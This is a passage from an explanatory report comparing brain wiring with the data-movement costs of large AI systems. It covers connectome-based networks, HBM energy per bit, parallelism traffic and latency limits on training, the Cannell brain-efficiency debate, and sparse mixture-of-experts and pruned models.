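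An engineer who wanted a good reservoir could therefore use a generic small-world network instead of one derived from a brain scan. Even that benefit depends on how the readout is trained. When the team penalised large readout weights, the advantage of the newborns' networks over degree-preserving networks fell from 2.38 standard deviations to 0.10 (in a smaller sample of five).

### Starting from the cortex of a mouse

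Another approach uses brain data only to set up a network and then lets training change everything. Beyh and colleagues did this with the positions of human cortical regions. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues used data from the mapped fragment of mouse visual cortex, where nearly 12,000 neurons have both a traced shape and recorded activity. They set the starting weights from the correlations between neurons' activity, gave the units the neurons' real positions, and added a wiring penalty. They compared 11 versions of the network on three decision tasks, with 20 training runs each.

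The version with every ingredient reached 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1% on the three tasks. The starting weights helped most. Using real positions instead of a regular grid also helped. The communicability part of the penalty had smaller effects that varied between tasks.

The most useful ingredient came from activity rather than synapses, so this is not clearly a success for copied wiring. That ingredient worked about as well when the team shuffled the pairing between neurons' positions and starting weights. Something about the pattern of weights does matter, since performance fell when the team kept the same connections but redrew their values at random from the same distribution. However, the ordinary network with random starting weights did poorly on two of the tasks. One of these only requires the network to respond to one signal and withhold a response after another, so the baseline may have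 had badly chosen settings. A better-scaled random start might have closed much of the gap.

### Good wiring for a brain that pays for wire

There is a general reason to doubt that copying a brain's wiring would improve an artificial network. Brains evolved to work well with limited wire, but in a simple computer simulation a connection between distant units uses no more resources than one between neighbours. Every network that is possible with limited wire is still possible without the limit, so the best network without it is at least as good as the best one with it, and will usually look different.

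*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) tested the effect of such a budget. Images passed through a model of the fly's eye into a connectome of 139,255 neurons. After three steps, a trained readout produced an answer from the activity of the Kenyon cells, which help flies learn. Training also adjusted the strength of each connection, up to a limit set by its number of synapses. The tasks were to distinguish blue from yellow, distinguish circles from stars, and decide which colour had more dots.

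All the networks could tell the colours apart. The table compares their accuracy on the two harder tasks with that of the fly's real wiring.

| How the wiring was randomised | Total wire | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's connections go to random targets | Much more than the fly | Higher |
| The same, with connections removed to save wire | Same as the fly | Higher |
| Synapses move only between pairs of neurons a similar distance apart | Same as the fly | Lower |
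| The same neurons connect, with different numbers of synapses | Same as the fly | Lower |

On the shape task, the fly's real wiring scored 64% and the networks with random targets scored about 70%. The network in the second row of Correig-Fraga and colleagues' comparison used no more wire than the fly's, in fewer, longer connections, and was more accurate. This contradicts their conclusion that the fly's wiring is the most accurate at equal wiring cost. The fly's wiring did better only than networks with the same mix of short and long connections.

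The team built only one random network of each kind, so these differences may not hold for others of the same kind. Their measure of wire is also rough because, like the straight-line measures for the worm, it ignores shared fibres.

Reservoirs give similar evidence for the objection. Bertamini and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Laura Suárez and others in which a human connectome had better memory than its rewired versions when activity was at the boundary between dying out and becoming chaotic. Away from that boundary, the rewired networks had better memory unless the comparison penalized the use of wire. Cho and colleagues describe a 2026 study by McAllister and others in which small pieces of fly wiring performed about as well as random reservoirs, but performed better relative to the total weight of their connections and were more robust to the loss of neurons. Robustness may be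 a separate benefit, since *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fly wiring could support several functions over a wider range of settings than naive random networks.

The objection fits Cho and colleagues' own result less well, because their networks had no wire budget and the fly's wiring still performed better by a wide margin. The number of steps may explain the difference. Correig-Fraga and colleagues gave signals three steps to get from the eye to the Kenyon cells, which favours networks with long shortcuts. Cho and colleagues' addition network ran for 64 steps, so shortcuts mattered much less. Training both kinds of network with different numbers of steps would test this.

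The objection also applies only to the best possible network, which training on limited data rarely finds. A restriction can then help, much as regularisation does. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) gives an example from networks that recognise spoken digits. Units that each received a band of neighbouring sound frequencies, as neurons in the auditory system do, gave better results than units that received the same number of random frequencies. They also did better than units that received every frequency, despite having far fewer connections to learn with.

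The restriction has to suit the task. Scrambling the order of the frequencies removed the benefit. In two visual tasks, grouping inputs by direction of motion helped networks recognise gestures but not objects, and grouping them by position had the opposite effect. Adorante and colleagues also varied how much each unit could compute by giving it more internal memory. The benefit shrank as the units became more capable, and it disappeared in the speech task.

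## What is the wiring cost of a large AI system?

A large AI system has far fewer wires than connections, and most of its wiring cost comes from moving stored numbers to the circuits that use them. Each connection is a weight stored in memory, and shared wires carry that weight to an arithmetic circuit each time the model uses it.

Many weights share each wire between an AI processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside it. A stack of HBM4, a recent generation, connects through 2,048 data wires, and *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) gives their top speed as 8 billion bits per second each. At 16 bits per weight, one wire can deliver 500 million different weights per second.

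The wiring cost of a large AI system therefore depends on the distance between the memory that holds a weight and the circuit that uses it, and not directly on the length of the connection in the model's diagram.

### The price of moving a bit

Engineers measure the energy needed to move data in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per bit. The energy per bit generally rises with distance from the arithmetic circuits, while bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, generally falls.

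| Where the data come from | Energy per bit | Bandwidth per AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Small memory on the chip | 0.12 pJ | tens of terabytes per second |
| HBM beside the chip | 3.4–6.7 pJ | up to 8 terabytes per second |
| Another chip in the same rack | 1–20 pJ* | 0.9 terabytes per second |
| Another rack in the same building | – | 0.05 terabytes per second |
| Another site | about 3,000 pJ* | depends on the fibres rented or built |

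*Projections for 2016–2017.

These figures describe several generations of hardware. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) gives the on-chip energy, using data for chips several years old, and the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the on-chip bandwidth. The HBM bandwidth is Nvidia's specification for its B200 chip, cited in *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026). The rack figure is Nvidia's per-direction rating for the same generation, and the figure between racks is for the older H100. The starred energies come from *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (Miller, 2016) and are useful only as orders of magnitude.

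Even current estimates of HBM's energy use per bit differ by nearly a factor of two. *RPU* (2026), a design study for an AI processor, cites 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* models HBM4 at 6.24 to 6.73 pJ per bit and finds that HBM3E uses about the same at its top speed. The two estimates may include different parts of the circuit.

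The 64,000-fold gap mentioned earlier is dated because it compares the 0.02 pJ needed to add two 32-bit numbers with the 1,300 pJ needed to fetch them from ordinary computer memory. Fetching the same 64 bits from HBM takes 220 to 430 pJ, which is still at least 11,000 times the energy of the addition.

Moving data farther within the hardware does take more energy. *RPU* estimates that moving a bit across a memory chip takes 0.2 pJ per millimetre, and proposes smaller memories partly for this reason. One such memory would need 1.45 pJ per bit, but would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

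A chip can also reduce the energy it uses per calculation by using each byte it fetches in many calculations. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. If it uses each byte 300 times, reading adds about 0.09 pJ to each calculation, close to the 0.07 pJ that *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* gives for an 8-bit multiplication. Large matrix multiplications allow this much reuse. Generating an answer for a single user does not, because the model uses most weights only once per token. Systems therefore process many users' requests together.

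Slow data movement wastes time as well as energy. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) models a processor with memory chips standing on end on top of it. Memory drew at most 6% of the power while a language model processed a prompt and 33% while it generated an answer. These shares are probably too low, since the study assumed that the processor always drew its maximum power. The upright layout used 13% less energy per token than a layout with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, mostly because the processor finished sooner. The memory itself used only 2% less energy.

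### Four ways to divide a model

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip), and dividing the work creates traffic between them. In each training step, a batch of text passes forward through the model's layers. A second pass goes backwards to calculate the gradients, which determine how each weight should change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, distinguish four ways to divide this work:

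- Data parallelism splits the batch. Each GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the copies then combine their gradients.
- Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer. The GPUs must combine their partial results in every layer, for every token.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of layers. The GPU passes its results to the one that holds the next group.
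- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many parallel sub-networks process each token. Different experts sit on different GPUs, and each token's data travel to the expert that will process them.

Suppose a model has 80 billion parameters in 100 layers. It passes 10,000 numbers per token from one layer to the next, and each batch contains 4 million tokens. The table shows the traffic for a single step if eight GPUs divide the work in just one of the four ways.

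| Method | Numbers sent per step | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2P(n − 1) | 1.1 trillion |
| Tensor | 4bLd(n − 1) | 112 trillion |
| Pipeline | 2bd(n − 1) | 0.56 trillion |
| Expert | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n | 6.9 trillion |

Here P is the number of parameters, n the number of GPUs, b the tokens in a batch, L the number of layers and d the numbers passed between layers per token. (The expert row assumes a model with the same layers but eight experts in each.)

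Tensor parallelism sends 100 times as much data as data parallelism in this example. With 16-bit numbers, each GPU has to receive 28 terabytes per step. This would take over nine minutes on an H100's link to other servers, while the arithmetic takes four. The faster links inside a server would take about one minute, and the transfer could overlap with the arithmetic. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism within groups of closely connected chips. For large n, splitting each matrix by both rows and columns makes the traffic grow only with the square root of n.

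With data parallelism, the traffic per GPU hardly changes as the cluster grows, but each GPU has less arithmetic to do. With eight H100s, combining the gradients takes about 6 seconds and the arithmetic takes 240. With 512 GPUs and the same batch, combining the gradients still takes about 6 seconds, but the arithmetic takes less than 4. The GPUs would then spend much of their time idle.

Pipeline parallelism sends the least data, but it can leave GPUs idle. If the whole batch moved through eight stages in one piece, only one stage would work at a time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces and sending them through in sequence leaves each GPU idle 18% of the time, and newer schedules can eliminate this idle time. Smaller pieces also make the GPUs less efficient, because they process fewer tokens each time they read a weight.

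Large training runs combine these methods. If network traffic were the only concern, a dense model (one without experts) trained on 16 times as many GPUs should use twice as much data parallelism, twice as much pipeline parallelism and four times as much tensor parallelism.

### How large can a training run get?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could be if it had to finish in three months. They measured a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations. They simplified the model to its matrix multiplications and wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to divide the work.

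For H100s, they found that hardware utilization starts to fall substantially for training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time. A larger model needs more GPUs to finish training on time, so each GPU gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. The arithmetic in a piece is proportional to its volume, and the data moved is proportional to its surface area, much as in Rent's rule. Halving all three dimensions cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data moved only fourfold.

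A larger cluster can still finish sooner beyond this point, though less efficiently. But at about 2 × 10³¹ operations, training reaches a latency wall, where adding GPUs no longer helps at all. The limit comes from work that has to happen in sequence:

1. A step through 100 layers takes at least 400 matrix multiplications in a row, two per layer in each direction.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
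3. Three months allows about 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens each, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10³¹ in total.

The limit is proportional to the square of the batch size and inversely proportional to the squares of the number of layers and the delay, so doubling the batch would raise the limit fourfold. But beyond the critical batch size, adding more text to each step barely improves the gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows as the 1/6 power of training computation. If it grew as the 1/3 power, as one study of language models suggests, hardware use would stay high up to about 3 × 10³³ operations. The estimate is therefore far more sensitive to how the critical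 batch size grows than to the hardware.

The 10²⁸ figure is now more out of date than the wall. In the H100 systems that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took as their baseline, the fastest links joined only eight GPUs. Newer systems use them to join whole racks. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a 120-kilowatt rack described in *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), joins 72 GPUs. In the simulations, extending the fast links to every GPU raised the first limit 20-fold, to 4 × 10²⁹, so racks of this kind should raise it by some smaller factor. Faster memory changes less, because the B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth but is also faster at arithmetic by nearly the same factor.

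Optical links between chips could extend high bandwidth further. *ChipLight* (2026), a study of designs for training clusters, finds that the links can already carry enough data and that the practical limit is the price of optical switches. But more bandwidth would not remove the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even with infinite bandwidth and a tenfold cut in every delay, hardware utilization for a dense model would start to fall at about 10³² operations.

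Batches have also grown. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has only 61 layers and was trained with batches of up to about 63 million tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula, and adjusting for V3's use of only about one in 18 of its parameters on each token, moves the wall to about 7 × 10³². Such large batches may be less efficient than smaller ones, though, and a much larger model would probably need more layers. Many developers also train smaller models on more text than the 20-token rule recommends, which takes more sequential steps and brings the wall closer.

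Money may run out before either limit matters. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ operations on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### Training across distant sites

A developer that cannot get enough electricity in one place may want to train a model at several sites. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, over 500 times the 9 microseconds allowed for a matrix multiplication. Tensor parallelism between two sites that far apart would add at least two seconds to each step, because each step requires 400 exchanges.

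Data parallelism suits long distances much better, because the sites need to combine gradients only once per step. In the 80-billion-parameter example, each of two sites would receive 160 gigabytes per step. With a step every 4 seconds, that requires 320 gigabits per second in each direction, which is expensive but possible with modern fibre. Google had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres by 2023.

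The sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange their accumulated changes. In tests with small language models, training across eight groups of machines worked as well as fully synchronised training, with 500 times less communication. The same reduction would cut traffic between the two sites in the example to 0.64 gigabits per second. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model with machines on three continents.

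With these methods, a large run may not need a single, tightly connected cluster. They do not remove the latency wall, because each copy must still go through its layers and steps in sequence. Splitting a run among more sites also helps only if the extra text they process together improves the model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is easier to spread out because many copies can make attempts independently.

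### How a brain's wires compare

A brain uses much less energy per connection than a chip uses to fetch a weight from memory. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) cites an estimate of 100 pJ for each spike and 0.01 pJ for each transmission at a synapse. A spike thus takes about as much energy as reading two 16-bit weights from HBM3E, but it reaches about 8,000 synapses. Dividing the spike's energy among them and adding the transmission energy gives about 0.02 pJ for each connection used, compared with 55 pJ to fetch one weight. A chip would have to use each fetched weight about 2,400 times to match the brain's energy per connection.

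The comparison is rough because a synapse and a 16-bit weight do different work. The brain figures are also indirect estimates, which amount to dividing a 20-watt power budget equally between spikes and synapses.

Estimates of energy per bit vary more widely. *Brain activity and cognition* gives the energy a blowfly uses per bit of visual information as 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or 0.05 pJ. These figures are inconsistent, because 10,000 molecules supply only about 0.001 pJ. Even the higher figure is about 70 times lower than the energy needed to read a bit from HBM3E, though the signals in the fly also travel a much shorter distance.

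Chips are much faster than brains. Axons carry signals at up to 100 metres per second and neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, each roughly a million times slower than the equivalent in a chip. Average firing rates are far lower. *Energetics of the brain and AI* calculates that more than about three spikes per second per neuron would exceed the brain's energy supply, so an axon carries no signal most of the time. A chip uses each wire billions of times a second and can therefore work with far fewer wires.

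### Is the brain close to the limits of efficiency?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that the brain is close to the practical limits for a computer of its kind. If so, AI hardware that matched the brain would have little room for improvement, which would make a sudden leap far beyond human ability less likely.

Cannell estimated the energy used by wiring, which takes up most of the volume in both brains and chips. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Cannell treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that must each use a similar minimum energy to pass a bit on reliably. This gives about 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre, or 0.01 pJ with elaborate error correction, which is close to what real chip wires use. For all the wiring in a brain, it gives about 1 watt, which is within roughly a factor of ten of estimates of the power the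 brain uses for signalling.

A second part of the argument, which does not depend on the tiles, is that a computer would need 300 kilowatts just to fetch every weight of a brain-sized network from memory 3 centimetres away, 100 times a second. A brain stores each connection's strength in the synapse, so it has to send only the neurons' signals, which are about 10,000 times fewer. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell acknowledges that chips make up for this by reusing each fetched weight in many calculations.

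DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) criticizes the tile model on the grounds that the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for moving one. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that the claim concerned only conventional computers, which cannot recover the energy they put into a signal, and agreed to state this restriction more clearly.

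In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes argued that even ordinary wires could use far less energy. He wrote that chips run their wires at about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch reliably, while a signal needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise in a wire. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so chips use hundreds of thousands of times more than the wires require. Saving that energy would take billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch, and Byrnes does not expect either soon.

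*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) calculates that a thick, 100-metre coaxial cable could lose less than 0.0001 pJ per bit per millimetre, under a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. The cable is far too thick for a chip, and the calculation uses its theoretical capacity, but it still shows that the tile model does not hold for all wires. The contest's organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, became much more sceptical but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

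Researchers outside this debate disagree even more about how close the brain is to a physical limit. According to the abstract of a physics talk, *Overcoming thermal fluctuations requires large energetic costs for biological computation*, the measured energy of sending a bit between neurons is at least a million times the basic thermal bound. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) puts the brain's power use at only 1.26 times its Landauer limit.

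The second estimate depends on how many bits the brain erases. Its limit of 2.37 watts implies about 9 billion bits per neuron per second, whereas Cannell assumes that a typical nerve fibre carries about 10 bits per second. The study counts each new segment of a neuron's voltage waveform as an erasure, and most of that detail may never affect another cell. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much energy useful computation requires.

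Cannell's figure has proved more accurate as a description of current engineering than as a law of physics. *RPU* uses 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre for memory chips in 2026, which is twice Cannell's estimate for ordinary wires.

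## Do sparse and modular designs make large models cheaper to scale?

Mixture-of-experts models reach a given quality with less arithmetic than ordinary models, but they store more weights and move more data between chips, which offsets part of the saving. Removing individual connections could also save arithmetic, but two teams that did this using brain-inspired methods did not measure any gain in speed.

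### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of a language model has two main parts: attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many parallel blocks, called experts. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, sets out the calculation for one token, which the model represents as a list of numbers, x:

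1. A small matrix called the router turns x into one score for each expert.
2. The model keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each chosen expert processes x.
4. The model adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and adds the total to x.

In symbols,

y = x + Σ gᵢ·Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, sᵢ is its score, and both sums run over the chosen experts only. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the model keeps two. The first two process the token, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the others do nothing.

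A router can easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then delay the rest of the system, while the others learn little because an expert gets no training signal from tokens it did not process. One remedy is to add a small bias to each expert's score, raising the bias when the expert is underused and lowering it when the expert is overused.

A model's total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has 1.04 trillion total parameters but only 32.6 billion active ones, because each token uses 8 of the 384 experts in a layer. It does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary ("dense") model with 32.6 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the dense model would need 65 gigabytes of memory and fit on one Nvidia B200 chip. Kimi K2 would need about 2 terabytes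 for its weights, which is at least 12 chips, and those chips would have to exchange data.

### A scaling law with a sparsity term

The usual scaling law for a dense model has a floor, a term that shrinks with the number of parameters and a term that shrinks with the amount of training text. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, added two terms for sparsity:

loss = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/[(1 − S)^δ · N^γ]

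N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of experts that are inactive for each token. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to trained models. Since 1 − S is roughly the active share of the model, the last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size.

A model with half as many active parameters can train on twice as many tokens with the same amount of arithmetic. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the amount of arithmetic and let the total number of parameters vary, sparser models always did better, and the best ones had more total parameters and fewer active ones. When they also fixed the total, the loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity, because a small model that is too sparse has too few active parameters. The best sparsity rose toward 1 as models grew.

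The advantage did not hold for every task. On reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser models with the same loss, perhaps because the sparser models do less arithmetic per token.

The router's arithmetic also eventually becomes substantial as experts are added, because it has to score every expert for every token. According to *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026), the router does as much arithmetic as the chosen experts once the total number of experts equals the number chosen times the width of each. With 8 chosen experts, each 2,048 units wide, that would take 16,384 experts, far more than Kimi K2 has. *MoRE* postpones the problem by compressing each token into a much shorter list of numbers before scoring. Shortening the list from 2,048 numbers to 16 allows about 128 times as many experts for the same arithmetic.

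A larger omission is that Abnar and colleagues counted only arithmetic. They acknowledge that memory and communication could cost more as sparsity rises.

### The traffic between experts

Suppose a model represents each token as 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight experts on eight different machines. It uses one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, where precision matters more. The traffic for one token in one layer is

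8 × 7,168 × (1 + 2) = 172,032 bytes

or about 172 kilobytes. An H100's link to other servers carries about 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, so this takes 3.4 microseconds. If the model has 33 billion active parameters in 60 layers, the arithmetic for one token in one layer takes about 1.1 microseconds at the chip's top speed. Chips rarely reach that speed, but communication could still easily take longer than the arithmetic.

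A machine needs only one copy of a token, even if several of its experts will process it, because its chips can share the copy over their faster internal links. The machine can also combine its experts' weighted outputs and return a single list of numbers. If 256 experts are divided evenly among eight machines, eight experts picked at random are spread across 5.3 machines on average, so sending one copy per machine cuts the traffic to about 114 kilobytes.

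Engineers can cut this traffic further by limiting how many machines each token can be sent to. With a limit of four, the traffic is at most 86 kilobytes, half the original amount, but the router sometimes has to skip a high-scoring expert on a fifth machine. DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model with 236 billion total and 21 billion active parameters, considers only experts on a small number of devices for each token, according to Li.

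This limit has the same purpose as the distance penalties in small recurrent networks, but it is stricter. Training can keep a long connection despite a penalty if the connection is useful enough, but a token can never exceed the machine limit, however useful another expert would be.

### The best sparsity for a real cluster

In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) asked how sparse a model should be if the budget is a number of chips for a number of days. They trained about 150 mixture-of-experts models, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters, and fitted a scaling law similar to that of Abnar and colleagues. They combined this law with a program that estimates how fast a given model would train on a given cluster. The program accounts for memory limits, communication and idle time, and searches for the best way to divide the work.

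The Amazon team defines sparsity as the share of parameters that are inactive for a given token. For a fixed amount of arithmetic, predicted loss kept falling as sparsity rose to 98.5%, the highest value in the calculation. But sparser models use hardware less efficiently. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest. Cutting the experts into smaller pieces slowed training by a factor of up to 2.7.

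Once the budget was hardware time, the best sparsity moved away from the upper limit.

| Budget | Best sparsity | Active parameters in the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arithmetic, any hardware | 98.5%, the highest allowed | – |
| 256 chips for 20 days | 95.6% | 14.5 billion |
| 256 chips for 10 to 40 days | about 91.5–96.3% | 14–15 billion |
| 128 to 1,024 chips for 30 days | about 91.5–96.3% | up to 58 billion |

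In a smaller example, with 32 chips for five days, the best intermediate sparsity gave a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the maximum sparsity did, which is equivalent to the model choosing each next token from about 3% fewer options. The best sparsity did not steadily rise or fall as the budget grew. On larger clusters, the best models had more active parameters but were not sparser.

Keeping the hardware busy doesn't guarantee the best design either. Of all the designs that could train on 256 chips in 20 days, the one that completed the most useful arithmetic had 32 experts per layer. The best design had 96 experts per layer and completed 36% less arithmetic, but its predicted loss was lower.

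The predictions extend far beyond the data, since the best 20-day model would need about 150 times as much arithmetic as the largest model used to fit the law, so Sarkar and colleagues trained four larger models to check the ranking.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity | Predicted efficiency* | Measured efficiency* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 96.6% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
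| 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 95.6% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 66.0 billion | 8.5 billion | 87.2% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 65.8 billion | 7.3 billion | 88.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Useful arithmetic as a share of the chips' top speed, relative to the most efficient of the four.

The program correctly ranked the four models by efficiency. For much of training, the 126-billion-parameter model reached a given loss with less arithmetic than the 250-billion one, though the gap had closed by the end. The larger model took the lead much earlier when efficiency was measured by hardware time. Measuring the budget in arithmetic or in hardware time therefore affects which model looks best.

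However, these runs do not test the main claim that an intermediate sparsity is best, because none of the four models had a sparsity near 98.5%. The model that gained from counting hardware time was slightly sparser than its rival, and its advantage came largely from having bigger experts. The program also overestimated how inefficient the two sparsest models would be. If it makes the same error at higher sparsity, the best sparsity is higher than predicted.

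The optimum should also depend on the machines. Sarkar and colleagues used servers of eight chips and found that spreading a layer's experts beyond one server slowed training. A rack that joins 72 chips with fast links could probably hold more experts per layer before training slowed. Better software could also raise the number, since the best 20-day design was predicted to run the chips at only 12% of their top speed.

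This is the closest counterpart to a wiring constraint that anyone has studied in models of this size, but it does not come from communication alone. Small experts also slow a chip down because it handles small matrix multiplications less efficiently, and the published results do not separate this effect from the slowdown from communication. Existing models are close to the predicted range, with sparsity of 91% in DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen3-235B and 97% in Kimi K2.

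### Growing and pruning single connections

A mixture-of-experts model leaves whole blocks of weights idle for a given token. The alternative is to remove individual connections permanently, as a sparse brain does. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied wiring economics, trained networks this way in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*. At regular intervals, their program removes some connections, mostly weak ones, and adds the same number elsewhere.

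The rule for adding connections comes from research on how links form in brains and other networks. It favours two units that already lie at the ends of three-step paths through a close-knit group. Each intermediate unit on those paths adds

(1 + its links inside the group) / (1 + its links outside the group)

to the pair's score. The program then draws new connections at random, with better odds for higher scores. An earlier version always took the highest scores and soon got stuck removing and restoring the same connections. Another version of the method starts with half of all connections and gradually prunes them.

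Simple networks with 1% of the connections classified small images as well as fully connected ones or better. The largest difference was on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, where the sparse network scored 70.0% and the fully connected one 62.9%. Adding connections at random gave only 62.7%, so the improvement depended on the rule for choosing which connections to add. All three scores are poor for this test, since networks designed for images exceed 90%.

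The gradual version, with 5% of the full model's connections, was tested on three translation tasks using six-layer models. Translations were scored from 0 to 100 for similarity to a human translation. On one task, the gradual version scored 32.0 and the full model 31.4, a difference within the noise. Both scored 24.5 on another. On the task with the longest training, the gradual version scored 23.7 and the full model 25.2.

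The language models kept 30% of the connections in most of their layers. The table gives their perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty as the model's predictions.

| Model size before pruning | All connections | 30%, random regrowth | 30%, brain-inspired rule | 30%, rule with gradual pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
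| 60 million | 26.56 | 31.77 | 28.12 | 27.62 |
| 130 million | 19.27 | 20.82 | 20.10 | 19.85 |
| 1 billion | 14.62 | 16.37 | 14.53 | 15.41 |

The rule beat random regrowth at every size, but only one of the six brain-inspired models beat its full counterpart, by 0.6%. The comparison may slightly favour the sparse models because, for the two smaller sizes, each brain-inspired score is the best of eight starting patterns, selected on the same text used to calculate the score. At these two sizes, models with only 5% of the connections had perplexity at least 30% higher than the full model.

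Zhang and colleagues did not compare training speeds, because hardware that benefits from irregular sparsity is not yet widespread. Ordinary AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a block save little time. A sparse network also needs storage to record which connections exist. A map with one bit per possible connection would raise the storage for a network that keeps 30% of its connections from 30% to 36% of the full 16-bit version, and for a network that keeps 1%, from 1% to 7%.

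### Groups inspired by mouse visual cortex

A more regular pattern would suit chips better. *Neuro-inspired Ensemble-to-Ensemble Communication Primitives for Sparse and Efficient ANNs* (Konstantaropoulos, Smyrnakis and Papadopouli, 2025) bases such a pattern on recordings of mouse visual cortex, where neurons form groups that tend to fire together. A neuron in an upper layer becomes much more likely to fire when about 13% of its partners in the layer below fire at once.

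The artificial version has three layers of 1,024 units, and each layer is divided into eight groups. Each group connects fully to its partner in the next layer, and each possible connection to units in the other groups is made with a probability of 15%. This leaves about 26% of the possible connections.

| Network | Weights | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, same width | 3.15 million | 90.9% | 71.5% | 40.8% |
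| Fully connected, narrower | 806,400 | 90.2% | 68.4% | 38.7% |
| Random connections | 806,100 | 89.2% | 69.8% | 40.7% |
| Groups | 806,100 | 91.1% | 71.5% | 42.2% |

The grouped network used a quarter of the full network's weights and still matched or beat it. Replacing connections during training raised the grouped network's best scores to 72.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object.

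This benefit depended on how units were grouped, not just on dividing the network into modules. When Konstantaropoulos and colleagues assigned units to groups at random, accuracy fell to about the level achieved with random connections. The best arrangement alternated between groups that covered one part of the image and groups that mixed several parts. The advantage therefore seems to come from fitting the connections to the layout of an image, much as Adorante and colleagues found with bands of sound frequencies.

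Konstantaropoulos and colleagues describe the link to biology as only conceptual. They expect the dense blocks of connections to suit modern hardware, but they report no running times. About half of the connections are scattered at random outside these blocks, so a chip would gain little from the blocks unless it could also handle the scattered connections efficiently.

### How far do experts resemble brain modules?

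No connections join the experts within a layer, so they are more separate than any modules in a brain. But Béna and Goodman found, in much smaller networks, that separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions.

There is some evidence that it matters which expert processes a token. Wong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a fixed formula for assigning tokens to experts did worse than a learned router. But an expert can suit certain tokens without having a specialty that people could identify.

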